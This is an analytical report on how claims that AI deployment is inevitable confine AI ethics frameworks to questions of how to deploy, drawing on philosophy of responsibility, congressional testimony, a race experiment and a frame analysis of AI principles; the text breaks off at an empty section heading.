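# How Claims That AI Deployment Is Inevitable Limit What AI Ethics Frameworks Can Conclude

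## Background: whether to deploy and how to deploy

AI ethics frameworks are documents in which companies, professional societies and governments set out how people should build and use artificial intelligence. They range from one-page lists of values to binding law. Many rest on the seldom defended assumption that someone will build and release the system in question, so the only question left is how to do it well.

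Software that scores job applicants shows what the assumption that deployment is inevitable leaves out. The software reads CVs, and in some versions analyses recorded interviews, then gives every applicant a number. Recruiters look only at the people near the top. Questions about how to run such a system include whether it makes mistakes more often about women than about men, whether applicants know that a program ranked them, and whether they can appeal to a person. Whether employers should rank people this way at all is a separate question. One objection is that a face on a video carries no useful information about how a person will work. Another is that if most employers in a trade buy the same product, one low score will shut an applicant out of the trade. An audit that finds equal error rates does not address that exclusion. Someone could also think such software is well worth having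 but object to how the version on sale is run.

The two questions overlap when a regulator sets conditions so strict that no product on the market meets them. "Only if you can show that it works" then amounts to a refusal. A framework can therefore conclude against deployment if it requires the employer to do without the software when the conditions aren't met, but not if it only requires another round of adjustments.

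In this report, *non-deployment* means a decision not to build, not to release or to withdraw an AI system. An *inevitability claim* says that a system or capability will be deployed whatever a given actor decides. A *manner-only framework* is an ethics or safety document that sets conditions on how people deploy AI but provides no way to conclude that they should not deploy it. A *red line* is a use or capability that a document rules out regardless of safeguards. In the hiring example, the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, both sets conditions and draws a red line. It classes applicant-scoring software as high-risk, which means that vendors may sell it under conditions. It also prohibits AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace, however well the system is engineered, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety purposes.

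### The documents, their authors and their force

Statements of principles are the most familiar kind of AI ethics framework. Microsoft, Google and IBM have all published them, as have governments and international bodies, and they contain sentences such as "AI systems should treat all people fairly". They are not legally binding. Green (2021) writes in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that ethics boards and principles inside companies lack the authority to veto a project, and that the large professional societies for engineers and computer scientists have little power to punish members who break their codes.

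Toolkits and impact assessments turn principles into procedures. A toolkit may be a program that measures error rates across groups, or a set of prompts for a design team. The Ethical OS Toolkit, from the Institute for the Future and the Omidyar Network, is a set of prompts. One of the people behind it told an interviewer that the aim was a product "good for the world and good for your longer-term bottom line". An impact assessment is a form with similar questions that someone has to fill in, usually before launch. Companies adopt most of these tools by choice, though some governments require their own agencies to complete assessments.

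A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The developer writes and applies the policy, and can amend it. Laws and treaties differ because their authors can compel others. A regulator can fine a company under a statute, and a treaty binds the states that ratify it and applies to companies through national law.

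### An older idea: technological determinism

Scholars called the underlying belief technological determinism long before anyone wrote AI principles. Green defines it as the belief that technology evolves autonomously and determines social outcomes. Van de Poel (2020), in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, finds it in Jacques Ellul, who described technology as a force that develops largely independently of human choices, and in Martin Heidegger, for whom modern technology was a way of seeing everything, including people, as a resource. Both were pessimists, but American advertisers had been promoting an optimistic version since the early 1900s, in which each new device brought social progress. The optimists and pessimists disagreed about whether technology led to good outcomes, but both thought people had little choice in the matter.

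Scholars began to turn against technological determinism around 1980. Langdon Winner argued that technology looks autonomous because people misconceive it, and sociologists used case studies to show how different groups had influenced the same invention in different ways. Buzzoni (2020), in *Is Technology an Autonomous Process?*, points out that hardly anyone had held the strict form of determinism, since nearly all the writers whom textbooks call determinists accepted that society had some influence on technology.

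Sally Wyatt's chapter *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008) helps explain why the idea persists, by separating determinism as a description of how history goes from determinism as a justification. Historians can test the description against cases, but the justification is a reason someone gives for a decision, often to the people who will live with the result. In a passage that Buzzoni quotes, Wyatt found determinism, among other places, in the replies of politicians and policymakers to people who doubted the need for a new technology. *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers* (Leonardi and Jackson, 2004) describes executives who invoked the "inevitability" of technology to justify decisions they had made themselves. Showing that determinism is poor history does not stop people from using it this way, because they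 are using it to defend a decision rather than to explain the past.

A subtler version of the idea that technology is autonomous fits ethics documents better than anything in Ellul. Buzzoni takes it from the political scientist Bruce Bimber, who called it the "normative" account. On this account, technology counts as autonomous when people remove the norms behind it from political and ethical debate and use efficiency or productivity in place of an argument about ends. This doesn't require anyone to believe that machines follow their own laws. Someone writing a hiring toolkit may think employers are free to stop scoring applicants, yet include forty questions about fairness and none about whether to stop.

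The determinists were partly right, though. Van de Poel warns against overstating how far people can steer technology, which is hard because of complexity, momentum, and the lock-in that follows when everyone has built around one solution. These combine into a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, people can still change a technology but do not know what it will do to society; by the time they know, too much depends on it. For example, an employer can cancel a trial of hiring software in an afternoon, but no one has evidence yet about whom the scores harm. Ten years later the evidence may be in, but the department may have no staff left who read CVs. Van de Poel also notes that most of what makes a technology hard to change is at least partly social (organisations, money, power), not a law of nature. People can therefore make an inevitability claim truer by acting on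 it early.

### From principles to safety frameworks

The wave of AI principles began around 2015. Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements, of which 2 dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Another survey had found 84 by 2019, none of them from Africa or South America. These documents converged on a short list of values, including transparency, fairness, responsibility and privacy. Green objects that the whole effort "centers debates about how to build better technology rather than whether" to build it. This reading draws heavily on *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, a study by Greene, Hoffmann and Stark of seven value statements.

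The European Commission's expert group on AI did consider red lines, meaning uses of AI that its 2019 guidelines would rule out. The group had 52 members, four of them ethicists, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger was responsible for drafting the red lines. By his account, which Green retells, industry representatives who wanted a "positive vision" removed them. This is the account of one angry participant. Prohibitions did return a few years later in the AI Act, where lawmakers rather than an expert group made the final decision.

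Anthropic published the first developer safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Unlike the earlier principles, these frameworks list dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do if a model acquires them, which can include withholding the model. Some also consider marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a stated baseline such as competitors' models. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but a California law signed in September 2025 required the largest developers to publish one.

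By late 2026, all these kinds of document exist side by side, and some contain real prohibitions. If its critics are right, the assumption that AI deployment is inevitable has survived this change in form. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) describes a worldview "dominant within computing today" that presupposes a future shaped by AI, and argues that reformers who accept it can only moderate or delay the harms. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* finds the same resignation in the popular word "guardrails", which suggests people putting up barriers beside a road whose direction they take as given.

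### A forecast, a rivalry and a claim of futility

People who call AI inevitable can mean quite different things. Most of these meanings appeared in six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) grouped statements from about 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses into themes. Inevitability was one of three ideas that industry representatives repeatedly put forward and senators took up. This kind of thematic analysis shows who made the claims but does not measure how much they influenced anyone's vote.

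Some of the statements were forecasts. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," said William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, because the algorithms are public and people can send software across the world at the press of a button. Evidence about how far the knowledge has spread, what a system costs, and who wants it can support or weaken such a forecast. Dally's evidence concerns the technology in general, so we can infer very little from it about whether employers will keep scoring applicants from video. Opponents of a technology also rely on forecasts. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* describes arguments against genetic enhancement in which one permitted step leads "inevitably" to an unacceptable one.

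Other statements were about competition. Dally asked senators to weigh security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead", and Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese systems that reinforce the values of the Communist Party. The argument in such statements is that a rival will gain if the U.S. holds back, which makes sense only if the outcome is not fixed and the U.S. can still lose its lead.

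A claim of futility is narrower than either. It holds that one actor's restraint would change nothing because others would do the same thing anyway. The claim depends on replaceability, the extent to which others would supply the same system and cause the same harm if that actor abstained. Senator Richard Blumenthal came close to this claim when he said of the pause in AI development that experts had requested, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush without law enforcement. As the subcommittee's chair rather than a bystander, he was in effect predicting what legislators like himself would fail to do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, left out restraint altogether when he described two courses for the company. It could release systems gradually to give society time to adjust, or build something very powerful in secret and drop it on the world all at once.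 Leach calls this a false dichotomy because it leaves open only when and how to release.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. A vendor of hiring software may believe that most employers will score applicants by 2035, but that its own customers will go without emotion scores for years if it refuses to sell them. The vendor may also be sure that it will lose contracts to a rival, but the lost revenue doesn't determine how many applicants are harmed.

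Leach points out that witnesses said both that nothing could stop AI and that clumsy regulation might stall it. These claims seem to contradict each other, but they are consistent if the worldwide spread of AI is certain and the American lead is fragile. The case against regulation then depends on the value of that lead, which is one interest to weigh against others, and no longer on inevitability. Some in the industry left more room for refusing some uses of AI. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for rules on "specific use cases, not regulating the technology itself", which would still let a legislature ban a use outright.

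### Markets and rivals

People who make these claims today usually appeal to customers, investors and competitors, and very few appeal to a hidden logic of machines. *Resisting technological inevitability* (Zenz and Powles, 2024) starts from the writer Shoshana Zuboff's accusation that the technology industry conflates "commercial imperatives and technological necessity". The difference matters in practice because prices, liability, bans and public dislike can all strengthen or weaken a commercial pressure. The pressure may still be very strong, and a company that ignores it may go under.

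People also have a financial reason to make deterministic claims. According to *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, both venture capitalists and the US National Science Foundation like to hear them in a sales pitch. Research on expectations, reviewed in *Digital Futures in an Ageing Society*, suggests that predictions influence investment and policy, and that people who treat one future as certain stop considering others.

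Zenz and Powles trace the history of one such prediction. Wing, the drone-delivery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, told the public that the question was "not if drones will be a part of our future" but how to manage a future already here. Its first suburban trial began in 2018 in Bonython, a part of Canberra with about 4,000 residents. Only 164 of them could order, but all of them heard the drones. Wing covered the whole cost of delivery, so the trial revealed little about what people would pay for it. Residents organised, a parliamentary inquiry followed in 2019, and Wing left Canberra in 2023, which Zenz and Powles credit to the resistance. By then, however, the company had a larger business in Logan, in Queensland, which took more than half of its 100,000 deliveries in 2021. Wing was right that delivery drones would operate somewhere in Australia, but that did not give the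 people of Bonython a good reason to discuss only how the drones should fly there.

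## The argument from "it will happen anyway" to "only the manner is open"

Many people go straight from a forecast like Wing's to the conclusion that they should discuss only how to deploy a system. They seldom write down the steps in between, which go roughly like this:

1. Someone will deploy this system, whatever our company decides.
2. So our company cannot prevent its deployment.
3. Nobody can have a duty to prevent what they cannot prevent.
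4. So our company has no duty to prevent its deployment.
5. So the only thing left to judge is how our company deploys it.

The principle about duties in line 3, which philosophers call "ought implies can", is hard to fault. It explains why a lifeguard in Sydney has no duty to rescue a swimmer in Brighton. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, build a version of it into their logic of obligation, in which nobody can be obliged to bring something about once it is settled that it will not happen.

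Line 5 doesn't follow from line 4 alone, because a company that can't prevent a deployment can still stay out of it. A vendor of hiring software cannot stop its rivals from selling emotion scores, but it can take its own off the market in a week. Having no duty to stop the trade doesn't give the vendor permission to join it. To reach line 5, one must also assume that a company's conduct can be wrong only if the world would have gone better without it. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, believe something close to this. The position is serious but contested, and people who say "it's coming anyway" rarely mention that they are relying on it.

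The missing premise is easy to overlook partly because "AI will be deployed" names no deployer. A speaker can start with a forecast, "someone will deploy it", and end with advice to a particular company, "we must deploy it well", without defending "we will deploy it", which is a decision the company has yet to make. The meaning of "it" can also shift, from AI in general to one product this spring.

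### Anthropic's calculated bet

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an unusually frank version of the argument in a document it uses to train its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains why a company that thinks AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history is building it. Anthropic is making "a calculated bet" that taking part is better than abstaining. If powerful AI "is coming regardless", the company argues, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. It adds that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that it takes "full responsibility" for its actions regardless.

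This is a better argument than the five lines above. It begins with an "if", treats abstaining as something Anthropic could do, and compares that with taking part. Anthropic doesn't use the forecast to escape blame, and it grants that many "good, wise, and reasonable humans" disagree with its strategy. So Anthropic does consider whether to build, and decides that it should.

Neither passage, though, estimates how much later powerful AI would arrive without Anthropic, or how much worse the other developers would behave, and a bet of this kind depends on both. Askell and colleagues explain that Anthropic sells its models as well as studying them because revenue pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. That is a reason to have products, but it doesn't settle whether to release any particular one, since a company can stay at the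 frontier and still withhold a model.

Another part of the constitution is in some tension with the bet. Claude is to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as "a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". But an officer can usually find another soldier, so if being replaceable excused taking part, the soldier would have no reason to refuse. A defender of Anthropic can answer that refusals matter because they spread, and an army cannot fire if enough soldiers refuse. That is a good answer, but it also applies to AI companies, and there are far fewer of them than there are soldiers.

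Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects instead that a company in San Francisco chose the values of a system that people use in dozens of countries. Abiri considers the reply that someone has to decide and that Anthropic is at least deciding thoughtfully, and answers that being open about a decision does not give anyone the authority to make it. The reply has the same gap as the inevitability argument, because someone does have to decide, but that doesn't establish who it should be.

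### Gentle murder

If a company really is going to deploy a harmful system, it should do so as carefully as it can, and a guideline on how to do that is useful. But it is a mistake to read the guideline as permission to deploy the system.

Philosophers call a duty of this sort a contrary-to-duty obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* defines it as an obligation about what ought to be the case if something wrong is true, and gives examples such as "If you have hurt your friend, you should apologise to her". The duty to apologise is real, but it does not make the hurt acceptable. "If you score job applicants, score men and women equally well" can have the same structure, so someone who thinks employers should not score applicants at all can still agree with it.

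The philosopher James Forrester showed in 1984 how hard it is to keep the two ideas apart in formal logic. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, sets out the derivation, which starts from claims that nearly everyone accepts:

- Smith ought not to murder Jones.
- If Smith murders Jones, Smith ought to murder him gently.
- Smith does murder Jones.

The last two seem to imply that Smith ought to murder Jones gently. But murdering someone gently is still murdering them. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, has a rule that if one act entails another, a duty to do the first entails a duty to do the second. By that rule, Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the starting point.

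Nobody accepts the conclusion, but logicians disagree about which step to reject. Forrester suspected the rule that a duty to do one act implies a duty to do whatever that act entails. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thought the derivation confuses what "ought" applies to. Joaquin argues that the paradox is badly formed from the start because duties attach to instructions, such as "Smith, do this", and never to facts about what Smith does. After forty years logicians have not agreed on a repair, but every repair aims to block the step from "murder gently" to "murder". A company takes the same step informally when it moves from "if we deploy, we should deploy fairly" to "we should deploy fairly", and then treats the deployment as approved by its ethics process.

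Loewer and Belzer's logic helps explain when an "if" duty becomes an actual one. They suppose that at any moment a person ought to bring about the best of the futures still open. In their example, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother and, if she buys it, ought to phone ahead. If she does not buy it, she ought not to phone and say she is coming. The duty not to phone becomes actual only when it is too late to buy the ticket. Until then, even a correct prediction that she won't buy it does not change what she ought to do, because she still can buy it. A company that expects to launch next year is in the same position. It can still cancel, so it cannot yet treat "launch fairly" as the whole of its duty.

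Whether the outcome is settled also depends on who is deciding. Carmo and Jones's logic, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates what is fixed given the decisions people have made from what would be fixed whatever they decided. After a board votes to launch an AI system, the launch is fixed only in the first sense, because the board can vote again. But for a fairness engineer who joins a month later and whom the board won't consult, the launch may be fixed whatever she does. Concentrating on how the system is launched can be excellent advice for her, but it is a poor excuse for the board not to reconsider whether to launch. An ethics document addressed to "everyone involved in AI" gives the engineer and the board the same advice.

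### "If I don't, someone else will"

The argument is much stronger with the consequentialist premise. Jonathan Glover examined this version in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003). Its central figure is a scientist offered a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job. Glover points out that a contract killer or the supervisor of a gas chamber could give the same excuse, since someone can always be found for those jobs too. Most people would not take it seriously from them. Yet it is hard to say what is wrong with the excuse if acts should be judged by the difference they make, as Glover broadly thinks they should.

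Glover rejects the familiar retort "What if everyone did that?" David Lyons had argued that once an act is fully described, asking what would happen if everyone did it gives the same answer as asking what would happen if one person did. The full description here is "taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take", and if everyone in that position did so, the amount of weapons research would not change. The answers differ only if the description leaves out how others will in fact behave. Acting on such an answer can be disastrous, since a state that disarmed because it would be good if all states disarmed might be destroyed.

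Glover finds more promise in side effects. The scientist who refuses can look for useful research that whoever takes the job instead might never have done. A refusal on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job and plans to do it slowly will have to lie for years, and may find it hard to confine the habit to work. But Glover admits that these considerations can be outweighed. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have little influence and a great deal to gain from the job. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, states the resulting view that an act isn't wrong if it would really make no difference.

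How much this helps an AI company depends on how much difference its refusal would make. Glover contrasts the obscure researcher with Bertrand Russell, whose refusal to go along with others could have mattered enormously. A developer with one of the world's best models is much closer to Russell, while a small firm that resells someone else's hiring software may be closer to the obscure researcher.

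Some harms also seem negligible only because many people each cause a small part of them. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and take one lunch each. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every one of a hundred plates. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. An employer is in a similar position when its use of a scoring product shuts an applicant out of one job among hundreds.

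Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers the harder case, in which each person's share really is zero. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, since he would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act alone causes none. The relevant set is the acts of the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have happened. That group includes both shooters but not a bystander.

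The natural objection is that this assigns blame without giving guidance. If the other shooter is certain to fire, putting down my gun saves nobody, and a company whose rivals are certain to deploy might give up its income for no result. Parfit takes this kind of point seriously in another example, where four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners and a fifth is standing by. If I am one of the four and can save ten other people elsewhere, I should go, because the fifth person will take my place and the miners will live. Here, being replaceable is a good reason to leave. The case differs from a product launch in that my replacement does something good, and I leave in order to do more good. Still, anyone who accepts the reasoning about the miners has to ask what would actually happen, and cannot dismiss "someone else will" merely because it is a convenient thing to say.

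### How much harm abstaining averts

A little arithmetic makes the question precise. Suppose a firm's deployment causes harm *H*. If the firm abstains, its rivals recover a share *r* of the use it would have had, and each unit of use does *k* times as much harm in their hands. The rivals then cause extra harm of *H* × *r* × *k*, so abstaining averts

*H*(1 − *rk*).

If *H* = 100, *r* = 0.7 and *k* = 1.2, the rivals cause 84 units of extra harm and abstaining averts 16. If the rivals recover 90 per cent of the use instead of 70, they cause 108, and abstaining adds 8 units of harm. Abstaining averts harm only if *r* is below 1/*k*, which is about 0.83 here. The table gives the harm averted for a wider range of values, with negative numbers where abstaining adds harm.

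| Share of use that rivals recover | Rivals equally harmful (*k* = 1) | *k* = 1.2 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| *r* = 0.7 | 30 | 16 | −5 |
| *r* = 0.9 | 10 | −8 | −35 |

"Someone else will do it" concerns only *r*. If rivals recover all of the use and are no more harmful than the company, abstaining neither prevents nor adds harm. To show that deploying is the better choice, the company also needs its rivals to be more harmful than it is, by enough to outweigh whatever use disappears. Anthropic's bet has this form, and the right-hand column shows how strong it could be if other developers are much more careless. In an extreme case invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless Jim, a visitor, shoots one of them, so *r* is 1 and *k* is 20. A company has to estimate these values, which Williams could stipulate, and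 it usually does so when it would profit from a high estimate.

When companies discount harms that rivals would have caused anyway, they still tend to count their products' benefits in full. But if rivals would supply 90 per cent of the same use, they would also supply most of the good it does. A vendor that discounts its product's harms this way therefore cannot take credit for every hour the product saves. If rivals' products are as useful as its own, only a tenth of those hours are due to the vendor.

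The share *r* also changes over time. Abiri describes how Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government then banned Claude from its agencies, but the military was still using it in the war with Iran in March because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. The government wanted to switch and had other suppliers, but it could not do so in a few weeks. If rivals need two years to fill a gap completely, abstaining averts two years of harm and gives people that time to gather evidence or pass a law.

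The formula treats the rivals' opportunities as given, so it leaves out law, which can close the market to all of them at once. It also leaves out a firm's influence on how its rivals behave. Suppose the rivals already cause 400 units of harm through their own customers. If one firm's refusal led them to cut this by only 2 per cent, that would avert 8 units and cancel the loss in the example with *r* = 0.9. But Askell and colleagues expect Anthropic's commercial success to improve industry norms, and if that cut the rivals' harm by 2 per cent, the same 8 units would count in favour of deploying.

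The remaining omission is complicity, which no choice of *r* and *k* can capture, as Parfit's example of the shooters shows. If five firms each cause 100 units of harm, and whenever one abstains the other four recover 90 per cent of its use and are equally harmful, each firm can truthfully say that its own abstention would avert only 10 units. Those five statements account for only 50 of the 500 units the firms cause. No firm's calculation includes the other 450, although all five could avert them by abstaining together. A firm that uses the formula to excuse itself therefore has at least a reason to support an agreement that would bind all five, and one that lobbies against such an agreement is helping to keep *r* high.

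### Competition as support for the forecast

*On Technological Determinism* (2015), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, gives the best theoretical support for the forecast that someone will deploy. In his account, states and firms adopt or reject technologies for many reasons, but those that adopt the ones bringing military or economic advantage tend to grow, and others copy them or lose ground. Eventually the advantageous technology is everywhere, including in places where most people would have preferred to do without it. This account doesn't assume that technology has a will of its own, and it can be true even if every decision along the way was free.

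Dafoe thought determinist claims were more plausible for whole societies over long periods, and accounts that stress human choice more plausible at smaller scales and over shorter periods. His mechanism gives good reason to expect that great powers will adopt AI that helps them win wars. It gives much less reason to expect that employers will adopt emotion scores in job interviews, particularly if the scores don't predict who will work well and so give employers no advantage.

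The mechanism also creates a difficulty for the people who most often appeal to it. Safeguards take time and money, so if competition is too fierce for any company to abstain, it should also put a company that deploys slowly and carefully at a disadvantage. Someone who says "we can't stay out, but we can do it responsibly" needs competition to be strong enough to force deployment but weak enough to leave room for care. That may be the case, but they would have to show it for the market in question.

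Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) examined this pressure on care in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies; the main analysis included 338 of them. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately: 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

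Fernández Domingos and Han found neither of the effects they had predicted, which were that players facing a 90 per cent maximum would be more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. Players chose Unsafe often in every group, though more often in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later. When they searched 2,888 decisions for other patterns, the clearest was imitation. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled if the opponent had just done so. This may partly reflect who happened to be paired with whom, because in a second analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the estimate was less than half the corresponding estimate in the main analysis and narrowly missed statistical significance.

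The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this was significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with leaders slightly more likely to choose it again. The claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is still a hypothesis that needs another experiment to test it.

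The design limits what anyone can conclude about competition itself, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group without one. The prize was also winner-takes-all, which made small leads very valuable. In a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice would win the 100 units at a setback risk of 10 per cent, even in the harshest group. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas real AI systems often harm outsiders. For the inevitability argument, the most important feature is that nobody could decline to develop the technology, because both buttons built it. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people race once they are in a race, but it can't show how many would have stayed out.

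If the imitation is real, it counts against the words "whatever our company decides" in the opening premise, because rivals' conduct then depends partly on the company's own. It is also a reason to doubt that a company can improve the race by joining it, since a careful developer that moves fast may push the others to hurry. Fernández Domingos and Han built a simplified model of the game in which players either stick to one choice or copy their opponent. At the 90 per cent maximum, the only equilibrium strategy was to start Safe and then copy. At the lower maximums, starting Unsafe did better. So in the model, the outcome of the race depends on how much of the risk developers bear, which courts and legislatures can change.

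### Approving of what one expects

People may also come to like an outcome because they expect it. Kay, Jimenez and Jost tested this in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). Before the 2000 US presidential election, they gave people different forecasts of whether George W. Bush or Al Gore would win. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's victory as more desirable when the forecast made it seem more likely, even if the candidate was from the other party. Nonpartisans showed no such effect. A second study, of students considering a change in their tuition fees, gave similar results. The researchers concluded that people adjust their wishes to their expectations when they care about the outcome.

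Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) suggests that expecting a change only partly explains why people come to accept it. Laurin tracked attitudes to a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, new smoking restrictions in Ontario, and Donald Trump's first inauguration. In each case people became more favourable once the change took effect, although they already knew it was coming. If attitudes to AI systems follow the same pattern, a forecast may soften opposition a little and the launch may soften it more. This is an extrapolation from elections and bans, which arrive on a known date and apply to everyone, while AI products usually spread unevenly and people can avoid some of them.

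People can rationalise things that really are going to happen, so none of this makes a forecast false. But it affects how to interpret evidence of public acceptance. If a company tells residents that a system is inevitable, then surveys them and finds that most are willing to accept it, the company has partly measured the effect of its own announcement.

The same tendency probably operates inside companies. According to Pomona College, Glover had a similar worry at the end of his essay. He feared that if people believed normally wrong acts were fine whenever they made no difference, they would talk themselves into terrible behaviour with bad arguments that their acts made no difference. Estimates of *r* and *k* are easy to bend in this way because they describe what rivals would do if the company held back, which is never tested if it goes ahead. The estimates deserve more trust if someone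 whose job did not depend on the answer wrote them down before the company decided to launch.

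## How statements of AI principles leave out not building

Organisations that publish AI principles seldom argue that AI is inevitable or estimate what their rivals would do. They tend to begin with advice on building AI well, so readers have to infer the assumption of inevitability from what the principles leave out. Greene and colleagues tried to do this systematically in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, their 2019 study of seven prominent value statements.

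### Seven statements and seven themes

The statements in the sample dated from December 2015 to May 2018. One came from OpenAI, then a nonprofit, another from the Partnership on AI, an alliance of Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook and other large companies, and a third from the Center for Humane Technology, whose founders had left the industry and now criticised addictive apps. Others came from Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning (FATML), a research community, and Axon, a maker of Tasers and police body cameras that had just announced an ethics board. Academics and people from industry wrote the Montreal Declaration, and human rights groups led the drafting of the Toronto Declaration.

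Greene, Hoffmann and Stark used frame analysis, the study of which parts of an issue a text emphasizes and which it omits. Greene annotated the statements and developed the categories along the way. For example, Greene coded a passage that stressed academic credentials as "expertise", a category later divided into types such as "technical" and "legal". Hoffmann and Stark reviewed the themes and noted where the statements diverged, and the team recoded passages in response to some of those differences. They ended up with seven themes.

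| Theme | Assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Universal concerns, objectively measured | AI affects all of humanity, and experts can measure its effects | FATML supports research on bias by "computationally rigorous methods" |
| Expert oversight | Technical experts, with help from lawyers, should find and solve the problems | The Partnership lists "experts" separately from "other stakeholders" |
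| Values-driven determinism | AI is coming regardless, yet people are responsible for the values in it | The Partnership expects AI to "undoubtedly" disrupt the labour market |
| Design as locus of ethical scrutiny | Design choices need ethical scrutiny, but business decisions do not | The Center for Humane Technology attacks the business of capturing attention, then mostly proposes design changes |
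| Better building | The remedy for harmful AI is better AI | The Montreal Declaration's principles concern AI that serves social goods |
| Stakeholder-driven legitimacy | Wide consultation makes a system more ethical, whatever comes of it | Axon consults a board that cannot veto its plans |
| Machine translation | AI systems should be able to explain their workings to people | FATML asks developers to plan how they will explain a system's decisions |

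"Values-driven determinism" sounds like a contradiction, since people can hardly be responsible for a force that they can only adapt to. Greene and colleagues suggest that statements of AI principles resolve it by making experts responsible for choosing the values, while everyone else adapts. The experts can then decide much about how AI is designed, but not whether to have it. Greene and colleagues also noticed that the statements presented new activities as moral duties, but not doing something as a suggestion at most.

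The Montreal Declaration raises some questions about whether to use AI, including whether an autonomous system should be able to kill an animal or run an abattoir. But the principles it proposes are about designing AI that eliminates discrimination or protects people from propaganda. On this reading, the declaration contains no principle for deciding whether a machine should run an abattoir.

"Better building" can leave an objection entirely unanswered. After researchers showed that facial recognition made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, Microsoft announced that it had improved its system's performance across skin tones. The technologist Nabil Hassein had already asked who would benefit from systems "capable of reliably identifying Black people". Hassein was worried about surveillance, which greater accuracy would make worse.

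### The exception that Greene and colleagues found

Greene and colleagues found only one suggestion that a system might not be built, in *The Toronto Declaration*. Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group, prepared the declaration and launched it at a conference in May 2018 (Access Now, *The Toronto Declaration*, 2018). It advises companies that they "should consider not deploying" a system if the risk of discrimination is too high or impossible to mitigate, but a company can follow this advice and still deploy the system.

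Greene and colleagues write that "No statement offers 'not building' as an alternative", but this is too strong. The Toronto drafters were firmer with governments, writing that they "must refrain" from using tools that discriminate and should keep "black box" systems out of high-risk settings if nobody can hold those systems to meaningful standards of accountability. The Partnership on AI also committed itself to opposing technology that would violate international conventions or human rights, a commitment that Greene and colleagues themselves call a red line.

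These exceptions are narrow, though. The Partnership promised to oppose only AI that would violate existing international agreements or human rights, and a government with a discriminatory tool can fix it and keep using it. The black-box rule goes furthest, because a government might have to give up an accurate system if outsiders can't examine it.

The current text of *The Toronto Declaration: Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems* gives companies stronger advice than the launch version did. It says that companies facing the same unmanageable risk "should not deploy a machine learning system in that context". The launch version also told states to offer redress "to the extent discrimination cannot be eliminated", which assumed that a discriminatory system might stay in use. The current text omits that phrase. It still does not specify who decides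 that a risk is too high. In practice the company will often decide, although the Declaration asks developers to submit systems with significant risks to independent auditors.

### What the study can support

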